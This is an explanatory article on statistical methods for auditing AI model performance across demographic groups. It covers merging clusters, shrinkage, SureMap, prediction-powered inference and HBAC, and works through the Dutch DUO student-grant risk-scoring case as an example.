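Tang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. The table shows how often 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities with 2,000 test cases, and how long the ten-group simulation took:

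| Method | Two groups | Ten groups | Running time, ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 90.0% | 93.3% | 22.6 minutes |
| Empirical likelihood | 94.8% | 94.1% | 16.3 minutes |
| Simplified version | 94.7% | 91.3% | About 1 second |

The full version is more accurate than the bootstrap but not much faster. The simplified version is over a thousand times faster, but with ten groups it needed more data to become accurate, reaching 94.9% with 8,000 cases. The simulations covered at most ten groups, so they provide little evidence about audits of hundreds of groups.

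The method's certificates are also much weaker than those of Cherian and Candès. It certifies a model as fair whenever the test finds no significant disparity, so testing fewer people makes a certificate easier to get. The two oldest groups in the six-group example would be certified as equally served, even though the data were compatible with a gap of 16 points. The method's guarantee for flagging is also narrower, because it covers only groups that don't overlap.

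*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, tests against a tolerance instead of exact equality. It certifies that a group's disparity is larger than the tolerance, which is the opposite of how Cherian and Candès use "certification". A group whose disparity equals the tolerance has a 5% chance of being wrongly certified, and for a smaller disparity that chance approaches zero as the sample grows. The method also gives a lower bound for the disparity, so an auditor can say by at least how much a group exceeds the tolerance. A group that isn't certified may still be poorly served, since the test may have had too little data to detect it.

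The paper offers a second kind of test for early warnings, which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer groups. With the paper's settings, the more sensitive version of this test would flag 12.6% of groups whose disparity is exactly at the tolerance. It would also flag about 5% of groups with no disparity, because part of the statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which doesn't measure how well the model serves that group. An ordinary one-sided test with a cut-off of 0.126 would give the same share of false alarms at the tolerance, fewer below it, and detect more of the groups above it.

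### What a launch team can say

The methods support different statements about a model. These are examples with a tolerance of 5 points:

| Method | What the team can say | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, with clusters tested on fresh data | "These three clusters have different error rates." | Whether the differences matter, and whether each group is in the right cluster |
| Corrected variance | "True error rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 4 points." | Which groups have the high rates |
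| Flagging | "These 20 groups have error rates more than 5 points above average, and we expect about two or fewer of the flags to be wrong." | Which flags are wrong, and how the unflagged groups fare |
| Certification of adequate service | "With 95% confidence, none of these groups has an error rate more than 5 points above average." | How the groups without a certificate fare |

Only the last statement directly supports a decision to launch, because flags can also be absent when a test has too little data.

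A team can combine the methods by forming clusters on half of the data and then flagging or certifying each cluster on the other half. Clusters are larger and fewer than the original groups, so the estimates are more precise and the correction for multiple tests is weaker. But a cluster's certificate applies only to its average performance, which can hide a badly served group within it.

Certifying every group separately avoids this but takes much more data. Suppose the known average error rate and a group's measured rate are both 10%. The team needs about 100 people from the group to certify, at the 95% level, that its true rate is no more than 5 points above average. Certifying 58 such groups at once with a Bonferroni correction takes about 350 people from each. The team would neither certify nor flag a group with only 60 people in the test set.

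## What happens to small groups?

The merging algorithm tends to hide small groups, including ones the model serves badly. A group with few people has a large standard error, which makes the test statistic small and the p-value large. The algorithm merges the pair with the largest p-value, so it can merge a small group with another even when the model performs differently on the two.

The 70+ group in the six-group example avoided the worst of this because people in their sixties also had a high error rate. Without the 60–69 group, the run has five groups and a p-value threshold of 0.05/25, or 0.002, which corresponds to a statistic of 9.55:

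| Round | Most similar pair | Statistic | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–29 and 30–39 | 0.425 | 0.514 | Merge, at 8.2% |
| 2 | 40–49 and 50–59 | 0.429 | 0.512 | Merge, at 11.2% |
| 3 | 40–59 and 70+ | 6.03 | 0.014 | Merge, at 11.3% |
| 4 | 20–39 and the rest | 33.4 | 0.000000007 | Stop |

The developers would see two clusters, with error rates of 8.2% and 11.3%. They would not see that the model is wrong for a quarter of the people aged 70 and over. Adding these 60 people to the second cluster raised its rate by only 0.1 points, because they carry 0.6% of its weight. The difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not meet the stricter threshold. The group would have stayed separate if it had contained 96 people with the same error rate, or if the model had made 18 errors on the 60 people instead of 15. By the same formula, a group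 of ten people for whom the model was wrong half the time would also have been merged into the cluster.

Merging works much better when several small groups share a problem. If ten groups of 60 people each had an error rate of 25%, they would usually merge with one another first, because their rates are closest. Comparing the resulting cluster of 600 people with the 40–59 cluster would give a statistic of about 57. The algorithm is most likely to miss a small group whose error rate is unlike that of any other group.

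Sepehri and DiCiccio criticise Gaussian mixtures for assigning imprecisely measured groups to clusters somewhat arbitrarily. Their own algorithm produces tidier clusters, but its placement of these groups is hardly better justified, because it uses no more information about them.

### Small groups and standard errors

A group with no errors causes the opposite problem, because its measured standard error is zero. If the model is right for all 12 people in a group, the formula treats the true error rate as exactly 0% and keeps the group separate from the 40–59 cluster. But if the true rate were 11.2%, as in that cluster, the model would still be right for all 12 people 24% of the time.

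Herlihy and colleagues avoid this by pooling the variance. They assume individual results have the same variance σ² in every group, estimate σ² from all the data, and use σ²/*n* as the squared standard error for a group of *n* people. In the age example, the group of 12 would get a standard error of 8.4 points instead of zero and merge with the 40–59 cluster. On the diabetes data, 95% confidence intervals based on the pooled variance contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance missed it too often.

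Pooling also changes the result for the 70+ group. Its standard error falls from 5.6 to 3.8 points, and the p-value against the 40–59 cluster falls from 0.014 to 0.0003, low enough to keep the two separate. An exact binomial calculation, which treats the cluster's 11.2% as known, gives about 0.003, just above the threshold. All three p-values come from the same 15 errors among 60 people, so the choice of formula determines whether the group stays separate. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports the same weakness in simulations for clinical AI, where approximate p-values were poorly calibrated in very small subgroups, so exact tests are safer for such groups.

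### How many people does the algorithm need?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. For two equally large groups with true error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each for a power of 50% is

*n* = *c* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *c* is the cut-off for the statistic. A single test at the 5% level has a cut-off of 3.84, so distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 335 people per group. With 100 groups and the threshold α/*K*², the cut-off is 20.8 and the number rises to about 1,800:

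| True error rates | Single test at 5% | 100 groups | 1,080 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 335 | 1,810 | 2,610 |
| 10% and 20% | 96 | 520 | 750 |
| 10% and 30% | 29 | 156 | 225 |

With these numbers, a test has only an even chance of finding the difference. Detecting the difference between 10% and 15% four times out of five takes about 680 people per group in a single test, and about 2,540 per group when there are 100 groups. An evaluation of 1,080 groups with 2,610 people in each would need 2.8 million test cases with known answers.

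In the 5,000-patient diabetes sample that Herlihy and colleagues use, nearly half of the 32 groups have fewer than 25 patients. If two groups have 25 people each and the model's error rate is 10% in one, the rate in the other would have to be about 57% for the clustering algorithm to have an even chance of separating them.

Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often leave small groups out or combine them into a category such as "other". *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes similar omissions in American school assessments, where withholding results for small groups makes it harder to identify disparities and allocate resources. Leaving out a group or withholding its results hides it as effectively as merging it with others.

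### Borrowing strength without merging

An alternative is to estimate every group's rate separately but let the estimate draw on the other groups. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, or shrinkage, because it pulls each measured rate towards a common value. The simplest version is

estimate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × common rate, with *w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here τ is the typical spread of the groups' true rates, estimated from the data after removing the spread due to chance. When a group's rate is measured precisely, *w* is near 1 and the estimate stays almost equal to the measured rate, but a large standard error moves the estimate most of the way to the common rate.

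In the example with five age groups, a standard version of this method that Herlihy and colleagues describe gives a τ of 2.0 points and a common rate of 10.6%. The group aged 20–29 barely moves, from 8.0% to 8.1%. For the 70+ group *w* is only 0.23, so its estimate falls from 25% to 13.9%:

| Treatment of the 70+ group | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data alone | 25.0% | 16% to 37% |
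| Merged into a cluster | 11.3% | 10.4% to 12.2% |
| Shrinkage | 13.9% | 10.4% to 17.4% |

With shrinkage, the group is still reported separately and still has the highest error rate. But the narrow interval depends on the assumption that true rates typically lie about 2 points from the common rate. If the true rate for people over 70 is 25%, the interval misses it by a wide margin.

### Structured regression

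Two groups that share an attribute may have more in common than two that don't. For the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes sample, the most relevant other patients are the hundreds of other women over 80 and the other Hispanic patients. Herlihy and colleagues use this structure by fitting a regression to the groups' measured rates. Their model predicts each group's rate from three kinds of features:

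- single attributes, such as being over 80 or being female;
- the exact combination of attributes, with one feature for each of the 32 groups;
- averages of other relevant data, such as the number of hospital stays in the previous year.

The model has more features than groups, so it could reproduce every measured rate exactly, noise included. To prevent this, Herlihy and colleagues fit it with the lasso, a form of regression that minimises

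Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)² / SE² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients).

The second term penalizes the use of features, so a coefficient stays at zero unless its feature improves the fit enough to justify the penalty. With λ = 0, the model returns each group's own rate, and with a very large λ, it returns one average for everybody. The method chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the data and checking its predictions on the remaining tenth.

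To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the whole population, so they knew each group's true rate. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true values on six metrics. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. For selection rates, the error was smallest at an intermediate λ, so borrowing some information from other groups did better than either separate estimates or a single pooled one. Simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, but regression can also include other explanations for a gap and has established ways of computing confidence intervals.

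They also applied the method to recordings of 105 Black and white speakers, cut into 4,282 snippets and transcribed by five commercial speech recognisers. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, that evidence disappeared and the confidence intervals became much wider. A group with thousands of records can therefore still be small if the records come from few people.

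### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the same idea into a statistical prior, a description of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. For groups defined by sex and age, the prior writes each group's true rate as the sum of four random parts:

rate = part shared by everyone + part for the sex + part for the age band + part for this exact group.

Each part has its own typical size. If the age part is large and the others are small, older women's rates should resemble older men's, so the method borrows information mainly from groups in the same age band. It combines this prior with each group's measured rate, which gets more weight when the group is larger.

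The data must also determine the typical sizes, of which there are eight for three attributes. Khodak and colleagues choose the sizes that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the method's error without setting any data aside. The formula adds two penalties, one for moving away from the measured rates and one for following them too closely. Keeping every measured rate unchanged makes the first penalty zero and the second as large as possible. Full pooling does roughly the reverse, and the best settings usually lie in between. SureMap needs only each group's rate and size, plus a pooled variance, so an analyst can run it on nearly the same summary data as the merging algorithm.

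Khodak and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. On hospital records and on a language model's predictions of income from census data, it was significantly more accurate than separate estimates for each group, a pooled average and structured regression, and small groups gained the most. On speech recordings it did about as well as an older shrinkage method, and simple pooling was better when data were extremely scarce.

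The gains were larger when several organisations evaluated the same model and shared their group summaries. In one test, a model trained to predict income in California was evaluated in 50 other US states and territories. In a typical state, sharing roughly halved the error compared with separate estimates, and it made the estimates worse in only two. On 20 sets of speech recordings, sharing cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. However, the results provide little evidence about the rarest groups, because the tests left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, whose true rates were too uncertain to check the estimates against.

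### Adding unlabelled data

A small group may have few labelled cases but many unlabelled ones. A hospital, for instance, may have risk scores for every patient but confirmed outcomes for only some. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses both kinds of case, and requires scores from several models that perform the same task. The method learns which combinations of scores tend to go with each outcome, estimates the probability of each outcome for the unlabelled cases, and uses those estimates in place of the missing labels to compute the metrics.

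With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled emergency patients, this method reduced the error in group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labels alone. The advantage shrinks with more labels, falling from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 1.6 with 100 in estimates of overall performance. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population.

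For fairness audits, a more important assumption is that scores relate to outcomes in the same way for every group. The method learns this relationship from everyone's data and then applies it to each group. If the same scores mean a 20% risk for most patients but a 40% risk for one small group, the method will estimate that group's outcomes incorrectly and will tend to hide the problem the audit is meant to find.

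Prediction-powered inference avoids this by correcting the predictions within each group. Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 answers to one group and people have graded a random 50 of them. A judge model marks 12% of all 1,000 answers as wrong. Among the 50, the judge marks 10% as wrong and the people mark 16%. The estimated error rate is 12% plus the 6-point difference, or 18%. This corrects the judge's bias against or in favour of the group, but with only 50 grades the correction is imprecise.

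Recent methods combine prediction-powered inference with borrowing information from other groups. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) uses predictions to make each group's estimate more precise, then shrinks that estimate towards a value also based on predictions. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use all groups to learn how predictions relate to true labels, but keep a separate correction for each group.

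In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested a combination of predictions and shrinkage on 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100. They divided the answers into 63 groups by chatbot and type of conversation, and treated only a tenth of the ratings as known. In the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide with the ratings alone, 12 with predictions added and 7 with shrinkage as well. The extra precision was most useful in these groups because they also had the lowest satisfaction.

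On a second dataset, with 34 types of benchmark question, shrinking every estimate towards the overall average barely helped. Most of the improvement came from knowing which question types earlier models had done badly on. So borrowing strength from other groups works best when the analyst has information that predicts which groups the model will do badly on.

None of this helps if the labelled cases are unrepresentative. When Kawano and colleagues sampled answers that users had rejected about twice as often as other answers, their estimates stayed biased even as the sample grew. A company that grades only the conversations users complain about has the same problem.

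### The cost for an unusual group

Shrinkage improves accuracy on average across groups, but it can make the estimate worse for a group that really is different. Khodak and colleagues warn that it biases results towards smaller disparities, so a model can look fairer than it is. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* makes a similar point about pupils from marginalised groups whose results diverge from the general pattern, and proposes letting the data determine how much information each group borrows.

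A method that estimates a small group's error rate from the separate effects of its attributes will underestimate a harm that mainly affects people with a particular combination of attributes, unless it has enough data on those people to correct the estimate. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's product had an error rate of 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Without data on this group, adding the separate effects of gender and skin type would have predicted 12.0% (darker-skinned men) + 7.1% (lighter-skinned women) − 0.3% (lighter-skinned men) = 18.8%, about half the measured rate.

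Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, compared shrinkage with separate and pooled estimates in simulated clinical trials. Each trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups, and the drug did not work in one subgroup containing 30% of the patients. With separate estimates, the 95% intervals for this subgroup contained the true effect 95% of the time. This fell to between 73% and 93% with shrinkage, depending on the method, and to 15% with a single pooled estimate.

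Yet shrinkage was better at finding the subgroup. It ranked the subgroup worst in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for separate estimates, because smaller subgroups less often looked worst by chance. Shrunken estimates are therefore useful for choosing which groups to investigate, but not for concluding that a particular group is served adequately. Merging groups is riskier than either method because it gives every group in a cluster the same rate, with no sign that one might differ.

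### What to report, and when to collect more data

A list of clusters should come with a list of the groups that were too small to judge. For each of these groups, the developers need the number of people, the number of errors and an interval based on the group's own data, next to any shrunken estimate. The oldest group's entry might read: "70 and over: 15 errors among 60 people (25%, plausible range 16% to 37%). This group is too small to judge and is provisionally in the 11% cluster." A group of 12 people with no errors should have an interval too, since its true error rate could still be 20%.

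The ranges can also be used to check the clusters, because a group's range should usually include its cluster's rate. The range for the 70+ group doesn't include 11%, the rate of the cluster it was placed in. About one group in twenty will fail this check by chance, so a failure is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove there is a problem.

"Too few people to judge" should be a separate verdict from "no difference found". In the diabetes data, false negative rates did not vary detectably between groups, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues conclude only that the samples were too small.

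More data are worth collecting when a group's plausible range includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates and the answer could change the decision to launch. The new sample can be much smaller than the power table suggests, because the team is now testing one question chosen in advance. If the true rate for people over 70 is 25%, testing about 80 new people from that group gives an 80% chance of confirming at the 5% level that they do worse than the 40–59 cluster. But a worryingly high rate in a small sample is often an overestimate. If the true rate is 18%, the team needs about 260 people.

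Sampling small groups at a higher rate finds their members with fewer labels than sampling all users at random, but the overall average must then be corrected. If the team labels every case from people over 70 and one in ten of the others, each labelled case from the others counts ten times. For methods that estimate a group's performance partly from other groups' data, Kawano and colleagues offer a score that estimates the remaining error from the same sample, which helps show whether the team labelled enough cases. In their tests, the score overstated the true error by 7%, while ordinary cross-validation overstated it by a factor of four.

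## What can be done when nobody knows which group a user belongs to?

The merging algorithm requires a group label for each user. Companies usually record details such as country and type of phone, but they often don't know their users' ethnicity, religion or disabilities. An analyst who lacks these labels can try to obtain them, guess them, or search the recorded data for clusters of people whom the model treats differently.

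Privacy law is one reason group data can be missing. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). Age and gender are not on the list, so evaluating a model by age band or gender doesn't raise this problem. A public body can sometimes get totals for an ethnic or religious group from its national statistics office, but Holstege and colleagues say private companies cannot request these data.

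Analysts in the United States commonly guess which group a person belongs to. One method estimates ethnicity from surname and address using census data. Wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% in one group and 10% in another of equal size, and the analyst assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 18% and 12%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 6. Analysts also have to decide beforehand which groups to guess, so they can't find a problem in a group they never thought of.

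### The EU's exception for detecting bias

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has an exception that lets developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The exception originally covered only providers (developers) of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

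The exception now stands in Article 4a of the AI Act. It applies only where using sensitive data is strictly necessary, and an organisation has to meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits prevent the organisation from reusing the data for other purposes, and strong security protects them, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
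- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

These limits resemble what the EU's data protection bodies had asked for in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted the practice limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

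For most launches, using the exception is optional. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, after the same regulation postponed the obligation. They can already use the exception to prepare.

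A company that is allowed to use sensitive data still has to ask its users for it, and some will refuse. The ban on sharing seems to rule out giving the labels to an outside auditor, and the duty to delete them makes it hard to keep a labelled test set for the next version of the model. The company also has to show that other data would not be enough, which is a good reason to start with a method that doesn't need sensitive data.

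### How HBAC splits users

Hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) is such a method. It needs each user's recorded features and a value of the metric for each user, such as 1 if the model was wrong about the person and 0 if it was right. In the version that Holstege and colleagues use, it works like this:

1. Put all users in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the metric has the highest standard deviation, meaning that it varies most from person to person.
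3. Split this cluster in two according to the users' features.
4. Keep the split if each part has at least a minimum number of users and at least one part has an average metric no lower than the whole cluster's. Otherwise leave the cluster as it was.
5. Return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

The split in step 3 uses k-means with two centres if the features are numbers. For categorical features, such as type of education, it uses k-modes, in which a centre consists of the most common value of each feature. A person's distance from a centre is the number of features whose values differ between them.

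For a metric that is either 0 or 1 with an average of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is highest when *p* is 50%. If all the error rates are below 50%, step 2 therefore picks the cluster with the highest one. In the following invented example, a speech recogniser misunderstands 12% of its 10,000 users, and the analyst has set a minimum of 1,000 users and a limit of three rounds:

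| Round | Cluster picked | Standard deviation | Proposed split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 users, 12% | 0.32 | 6,000 at 8% and 4,000 at 18% | Keep |
| 2 | 4,000 users, 18% | 0.38 | 2,500 at 12% and 1,500 at 28% | Keep |
| 3 | 1,500 users, 28% | 0.45 | 1,100 at 22% and 400 at 45% | Reject |

The analyst gets three clusters, with error rates of 8%, 12% and 28%. The algorithm rejected the last split because 400 users is below the minimum, so the analyst never sees that the recogniser fails nearly half of these people. Like merging, HBAC hides small groups, but this is easier to predict with HBAC because no group below the minimum size can form its own cluster.

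The metric has little influence on these clusters, despite the method's name. The condition on averages in step 4 never rejects a split, because a cluster's average always lies between the averages of its two parts. With enough rounds to try every cluster, the order in step 2 doesn't matter either, because how a cluster splits depends only on its members' features. The metric then affects the result only if the analyst uses it to choose the minimum size. With few rounds, as in the example, the metric also determines which clusters the algorithm tries to split.

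Merging compares groups only by their results, whereas people in an HBAC cluster resemble one another in their recorded features. This makes an HBAC cluster easier to describe, but the model may work well for some people in it and badly for others.

### From film tips to public services

HBAC comes from research on recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or articles. These systems often cater to mainstream tastes and serve people with unusual preferences badly, and demographic labels are unlikely to identify those people. In *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users*, Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya (2021) clustered users by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a recommender uses to represent them. People can't readily interpret embeddings, so the researchers used a second model to find which descriptive features distinguished each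 cluster.

On one synthetic and two real datasets, this method found more severe disparities than other clustering methods or an arbitrary choice of groups. But some of these disparities could be due to chance, and Holstege and colleagues note that the original paper gave no detailed procedure for testing them.

The City of Amsterdam adapted the method to check its own algorithms without listing vulnerable groups in advance. Its version adds the model's errors to the features and gives them extra weight, so that people the model was wrong about tend to end up in the same cluster. The city tried three ways of splitting clusters on two synthetic datasets, the COMPAS data and one other real dataset. K-means found the largest gap in three of the four. In the COMPAS data, the worst-served cluster contained a larger share of African Americans than the other clusters. The city describes its findings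 as preliminary.

Using errors as a clustering feature makes it hard to tell a real performance gap from one the clustering created. With enough weight on the errors, k-means will put everyone the model got wrong in one cluster and everyone else in the other, giving error rates of 100% and 0% even if the errors were random. Testing the clusters on new people doesn't reveal the problem if the analyst also uses those people's errors to assign them to clusters.

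The Dutch non-governmental organisation Algorithm Audit developed the version described in the steps above, which clusters people by their features alone. It offers the tool as free software and as a web application for people who can't program. The tool forms the clusters on one part of the data, then assigns each person in the rest to the cluster with the nearest centre. It tests the clusters on this second part by comparing each one with everyone outside it, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of clusters.

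Holstege and colleagues used simulations to test whether these precautions matter. Each test used 1,000 simulated datasets, each containing 1,000 people with two features, divided into five true clusters. When the metric had the same true average in every cluster, the clusters that HBAC found still differed substantially on the data used to form them, but not on held-out data. When the true averages rose steadily from one cluster to the next, the differences still appeared on held-out data, only slightly less often.

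Testing several clusters without a correction produced a false alarm rate far above the intended 5%, even on held-out data. The Bonferroni correction kept the rate within 5% but made the tool miss more real differences.

Another simulation tested a metric based on the model's predictions instead of its errors. The outcome was equally likely in every cluster, so an ideal model would have made the same prediction for everyone. The trained model's predictions differed between clusters because both the predictions and the clusters depended on the features. As a result, an ordinary significance test often falsely reported bias. Holstege and colleagues recommend a permutation test in such cases that shuffles the outcomes instead of the group labels. It measures how much the predictions differ between clusters when the features have no real relation to the outcome. In the simulation, this test did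 not have the same problem.

### The Dutch student grants

The best-documented use of HBAC on a real system is Algorithm Audit's study of DUO, the Dutch government agency that pays student grants. Students could get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave every recipient a risk score and used it to help decide whom to investigate. The score came from a hand-written rule, not from machine learning:

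risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment).

The education factor was 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were young and lived close to their parents. The adjustment added up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their age records and how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without any adjustment, students aged 19 or 20 received these scores:

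| Distance from parents | Lower vocational | Higher vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km, different postcode | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 2–5 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |

The rule doesn't mention ethnicity, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years until journalists uncovered it. DUO had scored more than 350,000 students. The investigative platform Investico found that 97% of a large sample of court cases about alleged fraud with this grant involved students with a migration background. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the education minister about this finding in 2023. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

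Under European law, this is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. In an earlier case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a Spanish pension scheme indirectly discriminated against women because it treated part-time workers differently and more than 80% of those workers were women. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria and concluded that DUO's use of the algorithm was unlawful.

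DUO did not know its students' ethnic backgrounds. At first, investigators had to rely on surnames and their own assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Statistics Netherlands then supplied totals for groups of students, but not data on individuals. It counted students as having a non-European migration background if they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit used these totals to compare the groups directly. Holstege and colleagues later repeated the audit with HBAC to see whether it would have pointed to the same students without the totals.

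They started with all 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014 and left out 34,050 whose risk was unknown, for example because DUO didn't know how far away their parents lived. That left 214,599. The features were the type of education, the age band and the distance from the parents, and the metric was whether the rule had labelled a student high-risk. HBAC found three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
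|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 (26%) | 123,203 (57%) | 35,042 (16%) |
| Typical education | University only | Higher professional | Vocational |
| Typical age | 19–20 | No clear pattern | 15–18 or 25–50 |
| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly more often 20–50 km | Close |
| Labelled high-risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The differences held up on the 42,920 students in Holstege and colleagues' test set. In cluster 3, 49.5% of students were high-risk, compared with 14.0% of students outside it. In cluster 1, 3.4% were high-risk, compared with 25.6% outside it. Both p-values were below 10⁻¹⁶. Cluster 2 differed by only about 2 points, 18.9% against 20.8%, but with so many students even this gap had a p-value of about 0.000002.

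They repeated the analysis on 38,976 students from 2019. By then the grant was closed to new students in higher professional and university education, so most recipients were in vocational education. HBAC found only two clusters. The rule labelled 17% of the first cluster high-risk and 46% of the second. An estimated 14% of students in the first cluster and 36% in the second had a non-European background. On the 7,796 students set aside for testing, the high-risk rates were 17.29% and 46.34%, a gap of 29.05 points. The paper gives this gap as 22.19 points, evidently a misprint, since that is the figure for one of the 2014 clusters.

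### How strong is this evidence?

HBAC found a cluster with a high share of the students who suffered discrimination, without any data on their backgrounds. But this was an easy test, because the clusters came from the same three features that the rule used to calculate the scores, so they were very likely to differ in how many students were high-risk. The tiny p-values rule out a hypothesis that the scoring table already contradicts. The permutation test would not have helped, because DUO's rule was written by hand and shuffling the outcomes would not have changed it.

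The clusters did not even separate high-risk students from the rest especially well. Under DUO's rule, nobody who lived more than 20 km from their parents could reach 60 points, whatever their age, education or adjustment. Splitting the students at that distance would have produced one cluster with no high-risk students, whereas cluster 1 still had 3%. This fits the earlier observation that the metric hardly affects the splits. Holstege and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds, enough to try every cluster, so the risk labels could influence the result only through the minimum cluster size. They tried four minimum sizes between 5,000 and 30,000 students and chose the one for which the share of high-risk students varied most between clusters relative to the variation within them.

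The 2019 analysis adds little, because it used the same rule and the same features. A harder test would use a model whose inputs differ from the clustering features, or a case where the auditors don't already know who is at a disadvantage.

#### What the totals reveal

Using HBAC alone, DUO would have learned that its rule labelled half of a large cluster of mostly vocational students high-risk. It could have read much the same from its own scoring table. The important discovery, that many of these students had a non-European background, came from Statistics Netherlands.

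The estimates of background are probably close to the truth. The four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands form 160 combinations, and all students with the same combination are in the same cluster. The statistics office supplied the share of students with a non-European background in each combination, so Holstege and colleagues only had to average these shares, weighted by the number of students, to get each cluster's share. Error comes mainly from the office rounding its counts to the nearest ten and withholding results for groups of fewer than ten.

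But the clusters are a poor substitute for the groups. Cluster 3 contains only about 35% of the students with a non-European background, while cluster 2 contains about half of them. Most of the students in cluster 3 had a Dutch or other European background. If background made no difference to the risk label within each cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have been high-risk, against 18% of the others. That gap is serious, but someone who treated the clusters as ethnic groups would greatly overstate it, as 50% against 3%.

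An analyst with totals for all 160 combinations can estimate this gap without clusters, because the scoring rule gives the risk label for each combination, apart from the adjustment, and the totals give the number of students from each background. The totals also help show which parts of the rule widened the gap. Students in vocational education and those living within 10 km of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background, and the rule gave both groups more points. Students aged 23 and over were also more likely to have a non-European background, but the rule gave older students fewer points, so the age criterion probably reduced the gap somewhat.

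#### Flagged or wrongly flagged

The audit measured how often the rule labelled students high-risk, not how often it was wrong about them. Holstege and colleagues knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students, about 1% of the two years' total. These were the ones DUO had reviewed by hand, and they were not a random sample because its investigations focused on students with high scores. A false positive rate based on them could have been badly misleading.

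Comparing selection rates makes sense for this legal question, because indirect discrimination depends on whether a rule puts one group at a disadvantage, and any justification is a separate issue. But the comparison provides little information about accuracy, because the audit would have produced the same clusters even if students in cluster 3 had misused the grant much more often.

The metric also covered only one stage of the process. After the rule produced a score, DUO's staff decided whom to investigate. Erasmus Magazine reports that students of non-European descent received more home visits than others even when their risk score was low. HBAC could not have found this disparity from the scores. An audit of the whole process would also have to use home visits as a metric.

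#### Years after launch

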